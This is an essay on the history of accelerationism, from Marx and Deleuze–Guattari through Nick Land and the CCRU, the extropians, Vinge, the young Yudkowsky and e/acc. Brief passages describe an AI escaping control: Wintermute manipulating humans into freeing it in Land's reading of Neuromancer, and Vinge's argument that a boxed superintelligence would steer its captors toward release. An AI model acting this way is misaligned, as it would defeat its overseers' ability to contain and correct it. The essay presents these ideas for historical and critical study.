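# Accelerationism, the early Yudkowsky and effective accelerationism

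## What accelerationism means

Accelerationism is a family of ideologies whose adherents want to speed up capitalism, technology or the social change the two cause. They disagree about what to speed up and why. The British critic Benjamin Noys gave the word its current meaning in 2010, as a term of disapproval, and people with very little in common have since adopted it to describe themselves.

In August 2024 the head of ASIO, Australia's security agency, listed "accelerationists" among the terrorist threats facing the country. When an interviewer asked what the term meant, he described neo-Nazis and other white supremacists who want the present order to fall. By then Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley investor, had also declared himself an accelerationist, meaning that he believed free markets and new technology can solve nearly every human problem. The philosopher Vincent Lê compares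 the two cases in *The no-human future* (2026) and thinks both camps have misunderstood the original idea.

### Four uses of the word

Some accelerationists want to speed capitalism up to get beyond it. Noys coined the term for French philosophers of the 1970s who started from Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. On Noys's reading, they concluded that capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, so the way to get beyond it is to make it more extreme ("the worse the better"). Alex Williams quotes this reading in a 2013 essay for the art journal e-flux.

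People who accept the label mostly reject that summary. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, whom the reading list *U/Acc Primer* quotes at length, insists that nobody in the standard anthology of accelerationist writing wants capitalism to collapse under its own contradictions. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher argued that capitalism breaks up old hierarchies and then rebuilds them as social classes. He wanted to accelerate only the breaking up, which he thought capitalism itself obstructs. Williams turns this into a political program in which the left takes over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics and uses them for collective ends. He adds that technology will not bring this about without political action.

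The British philosopher Nick Land wants acceleration for its own sake, or at least denies that it has any other purpose. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to correct every departure from a set temperature. Capitalism "grows in order to grow," Land writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master." He also rejects the left's version of accelerationism. Williams needs technology to be separable from capitalism, but Land holds that anything that keeps the acceleration going is capital by its nature. If he were right, the left's program would fail, but his argument depends on stretching "capital" to cover every kind of self-reinforcing growth. A reader who keeps the ordinary meaning, private ownership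 and production for profit, need not accept the conclusion.

In a third use, accelerationism means speeding up technology to benefit people. This is how most newcomers first encounter effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that a few pseudonymous Twitter users founded in 2022. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible, and they oppose regulation of AI. Andreessen, in a passage that Lê quotes, calls the union of markets and technology possibly "the most pro-human thing there is". But two of the movement's founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...", so "human benefit" describes Andreessen's aim better than theirs.

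Finally, some accelerationists want to provoke the collapse of society. The Accelerationism Research Consortium, cited in Conspiracy Watch's *Accelerationism*, defines "militant accelerationism" as a set of tactics for worsening social divisions, often through violence, to hasten collapse. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the militants believe that the collapse has already begun. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the word in a heading of his manifesto. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) complains that the public has known accelerationism mainly in this sense since the late 2010s.

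In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) counts both the militants and e/acc as evidence that right-wing accelerationism has endured. But the militants' tactic is older than the word "accelerationism". Noys compares it with the violence of the Italian far right in the 1970s, and Lê compares it with that of an American group that tried to start a race war in the 1980s. The militants don't particularly want faster markets or better machines, and they have little connection to the other accelerationists.

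### Three separate claims

Accelerationists often combine a prediction that nobody can stop the process, a value judgment that its outcome is good, and advice to push it along. EBSCO's reference entry *Accelerationism* puts two of these into a single phrase, in which progress "is inevitable and should be embraced".

A person can accept the prediction, the value judgment or the advice without accepting the other two, as three views of driverless trucks show. Ana accepts only the prediction. She thinks the trucks will replace human drivers whatever anyone does, but she expects this to ruin the drivers' lives and wants no part in it. Ben accepts only the value judgment. He thinks driverless trucks would be a blessing, but he can imagine governments banning them for good, and he would rather wait ten years than see a hurried version kill people. Carla accepts only the advice. She expects little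 good from the trucks and believes a worldwide ban could work, but she wants her own country to build them first because nobody is negotiating a ban and a rival country is already building them.

The claims also support one another less than they seem to. If nobody can stop a process, pushing it may change when it happens but not whether it does, so anyone who wants to push has to explain why sooner is better. Nor does being inevitable make something good, since death is inevitable too. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, describes making this point to e/acc supporters who held that people should adopt the universe's supposed purpose of increasing entropy (roughly, disorder). The supporters replied that fighting the universe is pointless, and did not defend the step from fact to value.

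That is one opponent's memory of online arguments, but Jezos and Bayeslord make a similar shift in their own notes. They first argue that physics makes growth probable, then speak of following the "will of the universe", and then ask people to help the process along.

Other accelerationists have separated the claims. The "unconditional accelerationists", a group of bloggers active around 2017, came close to holding only the prediction. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) grants that they reject "praxis" in the left's sense of positive political activity and organizing, but not all action. Xenogothic, in *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, protests that readers keep confusing their position with Land's advice to "do nothing".

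### Yudkowsky and the vocabulary of superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, is the best-known opponent of building one. He and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*).

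Much of the debate is about whether an AI could undergo an intelligence explosion, in which it improves its own design and uses each improvement to find the next until it far surpasses humans. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about the returns on investment in thinking. Suppose that an AI makes itself 10 percent better at designing AI. If the improved AI finds another 10 percent, and then another, and each round takes no longer than the last, its ability grows exponentially, or faster still if the rounds get shorter. If the gains instead shrink to 5 percent, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total improvement never gets much above 20 percent. People who agree that machines can improve themselves may therefore still disagree about whether an explosion would follow, because they expect the gains to change differently from one round to the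 next.

The Singularity here means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The argument is that the future after that point is unpredictable, because a forecaster who could work out everything a smarter mind would do would have to be as smart as that mind. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach the Singularity, though people often casually use the two terms interchangeably.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered. Two overlapping groups have done most to bring existential risks from AI to public attention. The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong* from 2006 on. Effective altruism, or EA,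 is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good, and it made AI risk one of its main causes. Both groups also overlap with AI safety, the research field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing disaster.

Yudkowsky favored acceleration before he became an opponent. On November 18, 1996, aged seventeen, he announced two new web pages to the mailing list of the extropians, a Californian movement that championed unlimited progress and free markets. In *Sites* (1996), he wrote that one page included "the Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He kept this aim for years, and by 1999 he was writing *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work.

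The young Yudkowsky accepted two of the three accelerationist claims. He was sure that the outcome would be good and that people should push for it, but he didn't think it was bound to happen. Tim Freeman, a reader of his web pages, wrote to him that the goal should be to reach the Singularity with the highest probability, and not necessarily soon. In *Interim purpose* (1996), Yudkowsky answered that the fastest route was also the most likely to succeed. He argued that if the Singularity had not come by 2035 it never would, because time was short, not technology: "How long do you think things are going to last?" He was in a hurry because he feared that civilization would fail first, which someone who thought the Singularity inevitable would have no reason to fear.

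A quarter of a century later, Jezos and Bayeslord were urging people to "accelerate the advent" of what they called the technocapital singularity. Technocapital refers to markets and technology regarded as one self-reinforcing process. Their new movement had taken up a position very similar to Yudkowsky's early view that superintelligence should be built as fast as possible. By then Yudkowsky had become the best-known opponent of building it and was warning that it would kill everyone.

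### Descent, likeness and reaction

Two sets of ideas can match for several reasons, so a match alone doesn't establish lineage, the descent of one position from another. A historian also needs evidence of transmission, such as a citation, people or institutions common to both, or an author's own testimony. There is clear evidence of Yudkowsky's debt to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and finding, on page 47, a sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity". He says he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life, and a few months later he published *Staring Into the Singularity*, the page with the Interim Meaning of Life.

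In a footnote to their notes, Jezos and Bayeslord remark that Land, too, would emphasize the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence. The footnote shows that they had heard of Land, but not whether they got the idea from him or noticed the agreement afterward.

Family resemblance requires only shared traits, not evidence that either side took them from the other. Vincent Garton, a writer on accelerationism whom the *U/Acc Primer* quotes, says that similar conclusions have come from traditions "seemingly almost entirely unaware of each other". He thinks living through industrial capitalism is enough to suggest them. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, imagines a five-foot map of ideologies on which accelerationism and EA lie about an inch apart. This is a judgment of resemblance, and it doesn't depend on whether the founders of one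 had read the other.

The early Yudkowsky and e/acc may also be alike because both drew on a third source, and the extropians are the obvious candidate. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the extropian mailing lists writes that e/acc "is really about all the things we used to discuss" there. Yudkowsky's connection is secure, since he posted to the list himself. For e/acc, we would need evidence that its founders drew on the extropians or on people who had learned from them, and a former member's recognition of familiar ideas doesn't show that.

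A movement may also take shape in reaction to another. In a March 2023 discussion, transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, e/acc founder Jezos recalled that the group "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that". The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on effective altruism. This reaction is a real historical connection, because e/acc would have looked different without its opponent. It is not inheritance, though, because people could react against Yudkowsky's views of 2022 without knowing anything about his views of 1996.

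More than one of these explanations can be true. E/acc might have taken its hopes from the extropians and its choice of enemies from the rationalists. Where there is no evidence of transmission, the default explanation is family resemblance. This default is weak here because e/acc developed in live audio chats among people using false names, where influence leaves few records.

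## How speeding up capitalism became a philosophy, 1848–2003

### Marx and Nietzsche

On January 9, 1848, Karl Marx gave a speech in Brussels in which he attacked free trade at length and then supported it. Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, two years earlier, and English manufacturers were campaigning for free trade on the Continent. According to the editor's note in *Karl Marx's Speech On the Question of Free Trade*, Marx had asked to speak at a free-trade congress in the city, but it closed before his turn came, so he gave the speech to a local democratic association.

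The manufacturers promised workers cheaper bread, but Marx argued in *On the Question of Free Trade* that wages tend toward the cost of keeping a worker alive, so if bread gets cheaper, wages will fall and employers will keep the difference. He expected growth to make things worse for workers, because machines let one worker do the work of three and the others then compete for fewer jobs. He said Manchester's mills employed 1,088 cotton spinners in 1829 and only 448 in 1841, although the 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had.

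Marx still refused to defend tariffs, which he thought helped to preserve the existing order. He expected free trade to break up old nationalities and drive the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme, and he supported it "in this revolutionary sense alone". He also thought that once tariffs were gone, workers could no longer blame them for their poverty and would recognize capital as their enemy. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, put more weight on economic crisis when he explained the speech in 1888. He argued that free trade lets production outgrow the institutions around it and so creates the conditions for revolution soonest.

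Marx wanted to speed up capitalism only as a means to revolution. Someone who doubts that the revolution is coming has no reason to join him in voting for free trade, and Britain traded freely for most of the next eighty years without a revolution.

In *The Fragment on Machines*, part of his 1858 notebooks, Marx gave another reason to think that capitalism undermines itself. A craftsman uses a tool, but in an automated factory the machine does the work and the worker watches over it. Output then depends less on the hours people work and more on science and engineering. Marx argued that capitalists can't adjust to this, because their profit comes from workers' hours. Suppose a coat takes ten hours to make and better machines cut this to one. On Marx's theory, a coat's value falls with the hours that go into it, so the factory has to sell about ten coats to earn what it used to earn from one.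 Each firm must keep cutting labor time to beat its rivals, and together they use up the source of their profits. Marx therefore called capital "the moving contradiction" and concluded that it works toward its own dissolution. He thought everyone could then spend the hours saved on education and art.

He added that machinery doesn't have to be capital and would still be useful if it weren't, just as gold would still be useful if people stopped using it as money. The left accelerationists of the 2010s depend on this point, and Nick Land denies it.

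Accelerationists like to repeat a phrase from Friedrich Nietzsche, who had no interest in a workers' revolution. The collective Obsolete Capitalism, in *The strong of the future*, traces it to a note he wrote in the fall of 1887 and never published. In it he calls the leveling of Europeans, who were growing more alike, a great process that nobody should obstruct and that one should even accelerate. As the note's title, "The Strong of the Future", suggests, he was looking past the leveled majority to a stronger type who would rise above it. Marx and Nietzsche wanted opposite futures, but each was willing to speed up something he disliked because of what he expected to follow.

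### Deleuze, Guattari and Lyotard

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari combined the ideas of Marx and Nietzsche in *Anti-Oedipus*, published in Paris in 1972 and in English in 1977. They wrote it after the revolt of May 1968 had shaken the French state and the students and strikers had returned to class and work.

Psychoanalysts usually treat desire as a lack of something, while Deleuze and Guattari treat it as production. In an early example, they describe a breast as a machine that produces milk and a baby's mouth as a connected machine that interrupts the flow. They insist that the effects of such machines are real, not metaphors. They think factories and markets work the same way, with one part producing a flow of goods, money or labor and another interrupting it. If they are right, psychology and economics study a single process, and a change in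 the economy is also a change in what people desire.

Every society channels these flows through custom. They called the dissolving of fixed customs, roles and boundaries "deterritorialization", and they thought that capitalism causes it constantly because money can be exchanged regardless of custom. For example, a villager may owe labor to a lord and be allowed to marry only within the parish. If she moves to a city, she can sell her labor to any employer and spend the wage on anything for sale.

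But capitalism also fixes people in place again, which Deleuze and Guattari call reterritorialization. The villager's grandson carries a passport, votes for a party that wants to close the border, and pays a psychoanalyst who traces his unhappiness to his parents. The "Oedipus" in the title refers to Freud's theory that a child competes with one parent for the other, which Deleuze and Guattari saw as a way of confining desire to the family. They thought that capitalism always both breaks old ties and fixes people in place again. Firms profit when old ties break, but they also need employees who turn up for work and a state that protects their property.

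The passage that later made the book famous among accelerationists comes at the end of a section called "The Civilized Capitalist Machine", as noted in synthetic zerØ's *Nietzsche’s accelerationist fragment in Deleuze & Guattari’s Anti-Oedipus* (2015). In it, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one. One possibility is to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to do, but they compare this to the economics of fascism. They raise the alternative of going further in the direction the market is already moving, to "accelerate the process".

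They claim less than this slogan suggests. They phrase the proposal as a question, and say only that "perhaps" the flows are not yet deterritorialized enough. They also want society's codes to be dissolved further, which isn't the same as wanting more profit. Since capitalism works partly by rebuilding the codes it dissolves, a society that only dissolved them would no longer be capitalist.

Deleuze and Guattari don't explain why the re-fixing would fail to keep up. Marx expected crises to bring capitalism down, but they rejected that explanation. Neon Vagabond's *Deleuze and Guattari* highlights their claim that nothing ever died of its internal contradictions. On that view, a crisis may just as well renew capitalism as end it.

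Deleuze and Guattari borrowed from Nietzsche more loosely than their use of quotation marks suggests. According to Obsolete Capitalism (2015), they took the phrase from a book on Nietzsche by the French writer Pierre Klossowski. Pasquinelli (2014), in *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect*, calls it a misquotation and complains that people keep quoting the last lines of a long chapter and ignoring the rest. Nietzsche's "process" was the leveling of Europeans, which Deleuze and Guattari replaced with the market. In the 1980 sequel, *A Thousand Plateaus*, they warned readers against dissolving structures too suddenly.

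Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974). Readers of *Anti-Oedipus* could still hope that desire would be better off outside capitalism, but Lyotard denied that there was any outside. His example was the English poor who went into the mines and factories of the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that they enjoyed it, though the usual account is that hunger forced them to go. He claimed they enjoyed even the exhaustion, the ruin of their bodies, the breakup of their families and villages, and the anonymity of the suburbs and pubs. He expected this to disgust readers and invited them to "hang on tight and spit on me".

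The passage shocked people on the left, where Lyotard had spent more than a decade in small Marxist groups. The left opposed capitalism on the grounds that workers were its victims. If workers took pleasure in the factory, theorists who wanted to free them were speaking for people who hadn't asked them to, and mill owners seemed to have an excuse.

Lyotard cited no testimony from workers, though, and some of the historical evidence contradicts him. According to Marx's speech, a hand-loom weaver's weekly wage fell from 28 shillings in 1815 to 5 in 1843, and Marx mentioned the workers' struggle against the machines in his notebooks. Lyotard could answer, correctly, that people sometimes enjoy what they fight. But if resistance and compliance both count as enjoyment, nothing workers did could have disproved his claim.

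### The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998. He came to acceleration from the left. *Editors' Introduction* (Mackay and Brassier, 2011), the preface to his collected writings, describes an early essay in which he likened the modern world economy to apartheid, because it compels poor people to work for it while keeping them at a distance. He argued that trade and migration would dissolve nations and races if the nation-state and the patriarchal family did not hold them back. He expected women to lead the revolution against both, by force. Verso Books' *On Nick Land* likewise treats the earlier work as worth reading apart from his recent fame as a prophet of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement.

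The cultural theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick in 1995, and Land led it after she left academia. Its members included Mark Fisher and the music writer Kodwo Eshun. The philosopher Iain Hamilton Grant and Steve Goodman, later known as the dubstep producer Kode9, contributed to its pamphlets. The university disowned the group almost at once. The Paris End repeats a report that Warwick claimed the unit "does not, has not and will never exist".

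The members read Deleuze and Guattari alongside cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and took pulp fiction as seriously as either. Their central novel was William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), and Grant later recalled seeing worn-out copies all over the department's common room. They watched *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films and listened to jungle, a fast, bass-heavy dance music whose producers sampled similar films. At a conference in 1996, Land lay on the floor and croaked into a microphone while jungle played. The group published its pamphlets between the winter of 1997 and the spring of 1999, and a small press has reissued them as the CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024).

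Mackay and Brassier think it was a mistake to see Land as an English counterpart of the extropians, as some people did at the time. They associate the extropians with the hope of escaping the body, whereas Land liked Gibson because the characters' bodies and the network blur together. Land's reading did overlap slightly with the extropians'. One of the four references in his essay "Meltdown" is *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, which many extropians admired. The list does not include Vernor Vinge, from whom Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity, although Land uses the word "singularity" throughout the essay.

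Hyperstition was the CCRU's word for a fiction that helps to make itself true. Cyberspace is an example. When William Gibson's *Neuromancer* popularized the word, nobody could plug their senses into a shared world of data. Programmers and investors read the book, used its vocabulary to describe what they wanted to build, and put money and effort into networks and virtual worlds that resembled it. None of them had to believe the novel was true. Hyperstition differs in this way from an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy such as a bank run, in which depositors believe the bank will fail. Gibson's contribution is hard to judge, since engineers had been linking computers since 1969 and would have carried on without him. Land hoped his own essays would have a similar effect. If anticipation changes behavior, a vivid enough account of runaway capitalism might help to bring it on.

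After leaving the university, the group lasted a few more years, and its interests drifted toward numerology and the occult. Land, who had been using amphetamines heavily, suffered a breakdown. By the early 2000s he and the CCRU had disappeared from public view, and the CCRU's collected writings stop in 2003. Land later resurfaced in China, where he wrote for newspapers and produced a guidebook to the 2010 World Expo in Shanghai. Mackay and Brassier, who had hoped to win him new readers, were perplexed that he now celebrated the kind of city he had once wanted to dissolve.

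### Land's argument

Epoch Magazine dates "Meltdown" to 1994, and the CCRU opened its first pamphlet with it. Land mixes prophecy, science fiction and economic history in it, and he seldom gives reasons for his claims, though they do build on one another.

He begins with the feedback loop between commerce and industry. A merchant who opens a new market can sell more cloth, so the weaver can afford a better loom. The better loom makes cheaper cloth, and cheaper cloth opens another market. Land, in *Meltdown*, has the loop take off with the ocean voyages and commercial calculation of the Renaissance, and he lists the years in which it passes a new threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before it. The first is 256 years, the next 128, then 64, and so on down to a single year. If the halving continues forever, the gaps add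 up to

$$256 + 128 + 64 + \dots = 512 \text{ years},$$

so that infinitely many thresholds fall before 2012. Land calls the outcome a "technocapital singularity", the same phrase that the founders of e/acc used in 2022.

Land also regards the loop as a kind of intelligence. He defines intelligence as exploring and producing something new, as distinct from knowledge, which is sorting new things into existing categories. By that definition, a market can be intelligent without being conscious. Thousands of firms try out products, most fail, and the survivors amount to a discovery that nobody planned. Land describes capital as a "teleonomy", a biologists' term for the apparent purpose of something, such as a wing, that seems designed but had no designer.

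*Neuromancer* gave Land a picture of what such an intelligence might do. In the novel, a rich family owns an AI named Wintermute, which is cut off from its other half to limit its power. Wintermute manipulates the human characters into releasing a virus that frees it. Land thinks capital uses people in much the same way, through what they want. His view relies heavily on the novel. Markets do solve problems, but they can do so by trial and error, without a plan like Wintermute's.

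Deleuze and Guattari would have expected the escape to stall, because they thought capitalism keeps rebuilding the order it dissolves. Land dropped that half of their theory. In Mackay and Brassier's reconstruction, he rejected the usual argument for a limit, which is that a cell, a person or a society needs some stability to survive. He replied that this need explains why they resist being dissolved, but does not limit the process that dissolves them. He therefore read the warnings in *A Thousand Plateaus* as a retreat. He still had to explain why nations and welfare states persist, and he blamed politics. In *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, Lyddon quotes Land's 2013 complaint that anti-capitalism had dragged capitalism "back into a self-conserving social structure".

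In Land's argument, humans are mainly an obstacle. As Marx had seen, employers buy machines to save on wages, so the loop replaces people wherever a machine is cheaper. Land adds that owners serve the process too, because they get rich only as long as they maximize profit. Once machines can do the thinking as well, he argues, capital no longer needs workers or owners. He calls man a "drag" on it and writes that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Marx, by contrast, had expected the workers to take over the machines and enjoy the free time.

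In 2017 Land restated these ideas more soberly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* and added that as events speed up, governments have less time to deliberate between shocks. Their power to decide collapses as change around them explodes, which he compares to a hydrogen bomb, where a smaller blast compresses the fuel until it ignites. He suspects that by the time the public starts to discuss acceleration seriously, it will be too late to do anything.

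Governments are often slow, but Land assumes they always are. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible.

Land also treats Marx's 1848 speech and the passage from *Anti-Oedipus* as early statements of his own view that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing. He argues that capitalism already consists of constant self-destruction. His reading leaves out that Marx voted as he did because he expected a different kind of society afterward.

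### Limits, brakes and reasons to help

A feedback loop doesn't by itself imply endless growth. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound rises to a howl, but it gets no louder than the amplifier allows. Bacteria in a dish multiply until the food runs short. Mathematicians call a curve that takes off like this and then levels out "logistic", which is also Land's word for his series of dates. But the dates follow the halving rule, which allows no leveling out, and 2012 passed without the singularity he predicted.

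Land could reply that his argument doesn't depend on the date, and that capital, unlike bacteria, can switch to a new resource when one runs short. When wood grew scarce, English industry turned to coal, and later to oil. He writes that capitalism "has no external limit", and many predicted shortages have not happened. But this shows only that businesses got past particular limits, and a single limit they couldn't get past would refute him.

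Mackay and Brassier, who admire Land, say that no evidence could ever count against his faith in capitalism's inventiveness. They also point out that this faith conflicts with his own later theory. By the end of the 1990s he held that every organized thing, even a cell or a rock, is a form of confinement. Capitalism is organized too, so he needs to explain why it alone could escape.

Fisher, who had worked with Land in the CCRU, thought Land had discarded the most useful part of Deleuze and Guattari. In Fisher's view, capitalism can't shed the order it keeps rebuilding, because without that order it would stop being capitalism. For example, firms need courts to enforce their contracts, households to raise the next generation of workers, and customers with wages to spend. If these are part of capitalism, politicians who protect them are not simply holding capital back. The philosopher Steven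 Shaviro raises an objection about demand. In a passage that synthetic zerØ reposted in 2017, he rejects the common idea that desire is infinite. If people can have enough, their wants can't keep increasing production forever.

Land's best reply is that capitalism has needed these things so far but may not always. Firms already sell much of their output to other firms, and machines might one day trade with each other without serving any human demand. Software might replace the courts. Land's 2017 essay ends with a list of new technologies, starting with blockchains, which are shared ledgers that computers maintain without a central authority. The reply is coherent, but it turns a description of capitalism into a forecast about machines that no longer need people, and the loop between commerce and industry doesn't guarantee that anyone will build such machines.

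Even if Land were right about everything so far, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help speed up capitalism. Alex Williams wrote in e-flux that Land had a "hypnotizing belief" in what capitalist speed could achieve on its own. Readers who don't share that belief will want to know why they should support a process that will discard them.

Land would reject the question. He thinks the self that asks it is one more structure that the process will take apart, so its wish to survive doesn't answer the question. He also denied that acceleration depended on anyone's will, but Mackay and Brassier point out that he wrote as if urging his readers past every limit, which is hard to reconcile with that denial. Land could reply that his essays were a product of the loop, like the looms and the ships. That might explain why he wrote them, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to agree with them.

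## The extropians and the technological singularity, 1988–1996

### Max More and *Extropy*

A second group came to favor acceleration through science fiction, free-market economics and the hope of living forever. In the late summer of 1988, two friends in Los Angeles, Max More and Tom Morrow, published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine's subjects included life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration.

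McClellan (1995) profiled More in *The Tomorrow People*, an article for the British newspaper *The Observer*. More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and remembered the 1970s as a miserable decade when everyone thought the world was about to end. While at Oxford, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes the dead in case future doctors can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy.

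The extropians started an email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In March 1995 the institute had about 360 paying members, another 500 people followed the list, and the office was upstairs in More's apartment. McClellan attended a meeting in the living room of Tim Freeman, presumably the man who questioned Yudkowsky about the Interim Meaning of Life the following year. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, most extropians never met another one and knew the movement only through the list.

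### The Extropian Principles

More set out the movement's values in the Extropian Principles, which he kept revising. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, the programmer Hal Finney (1996) noted that a 1991 message had "Cooperative Diversity" where he was used to seeing "Spontaneous Order". In an August 1992 text, since reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, More wanted extropians to seek "personal power". He later changed the phrase to "effectiveness".

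*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists five principles whose initials spell BEST DO IT SO. This version, 2.6, was dated January 1996 and was still current when Yudkowsky announced his web pages to the list that November. More expanded the principles to seven in 1998.

| Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
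| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society, Self-Direction, Rational Thinking |

Max More used "Boundless Expansion" to mean greater intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the settlement of space. He thought evolution had sped up sharply once people applied science to their own condition, and he wanted to "sustain and quicken" it. He saw no need to limit growth, because when a resource runs short, its price rises and people use less of it or invent a substitute.

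Self-Transformation meant using technology on oneself, at first through drugs and brain implants and perhaps eventually through "uploading", or moving one's mind into a computer. More insisted that individuals, not the state, should judge the risks of experimenting on themselves. This rule is reasonable for a drug that harms only its user. But someone who builds a machine smarter than humanity is experimenting on everyone, and More's own objection to coercion would seem to count against doing that without their consent. He did favor "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he didn't say who should enforce it.

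Under Dynamic Optimism, More told extropians to expect success and work for it. He contrasted this with faith, which he thought makes people passive by promising that progress will be given to them. Like the young Yudkowsky, he thought the future would be good and that people should hurry toward it, but he didn't think it would arrive by itself. He also wrote here that acceleration was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to the Singularity. In 1998 he kept the remark about acceleration but removed the mention of the Singularity.

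Spontaneous Order is the idea that order can arise without anyone planning it. More took it largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, a rise in the price of tin gives every factory that uses it a reason to use less, even though no planner knows how much each one needs. In 1996 More expected society to evolve away from democracy, as well as from feudalism and authoritarianism, toward a network of independent agents coordinated by markets. By 1998 he was defending open societies in general, and in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More 1998) he denied being attached to particular economic structures as ultimate ends.

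Some members disliked the new wording. One complained, in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, about losing a phrase they had been "chanting over the years". More (2000), in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, replied that "Boundless Expansion" had sounded to many people like growth for growth's sake, a plan to "pave over the universe". He had meant improvement, and in version 3.0 he also ruled out pursuing technology for its own sake. Land, by contrast, was content to say that capitalism grows in order to grow.

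### Good, Vinge and Moravec

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000.

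Good's premises imply that the machine would design better than we do, but they leave open whether its gains would continue or shrink from one round to the next.

Vernor Vinge, a fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, developed Good's idea in *The Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

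Vinge expected the change to be abrupt because faster thinking speeds up invention. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test and discard a plan in their heads within seconds, while natural selection tests each design in the real world over generations. He thought a mind that ran such simulations much faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left other animals. Such a mind could be a computer, a computer network that "wakes up", people closely linked to machines, or a biologically improved brain.

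Vinge thought that if the Singularity was technically possible, nobody could prevent it. Even if every government feared it, work towards it would continue, because advances in automation would bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them would only ensure "that someone else will get them first".

Vinge rejected two proposals for controlling a superhuman machine. The first was to lock it up and use only its advice. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could do a year's planning in about half a minute of the captors' time, and would sooner or later find helpful-sounding advice that led to escape. The second proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, so competitors would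 prefer machines without them.

Vinge's case against bans is strongest when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and valuable to whoever gets it first. A ban is more likely to work if the technology requires conspicuous factories, or if governments expect it to harm its owner too. Vinge assumed that the advantages of a technology would always outweigh even deadly fear of it, and he didn't examine cases in which governments had cooperated.

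Vinge also did not urge anyone to hasten the Singularity. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and wrote that he would be more comfortable contemplating these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that nobody can stop, but that a small nudge at the start might redirect. He favored research on amplifying human intelligence, so that people could take part in the change, though he admitted that he had hoped to find a clearly safer route and hadn't.

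Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much more cheerful. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture instead of our genes. He expected them to surpass and replace us, and he welcomed this much as a parent might. He also imagined that people could join them by having a robot surgeon replace their brains, layer by layer, with a computer simulation.

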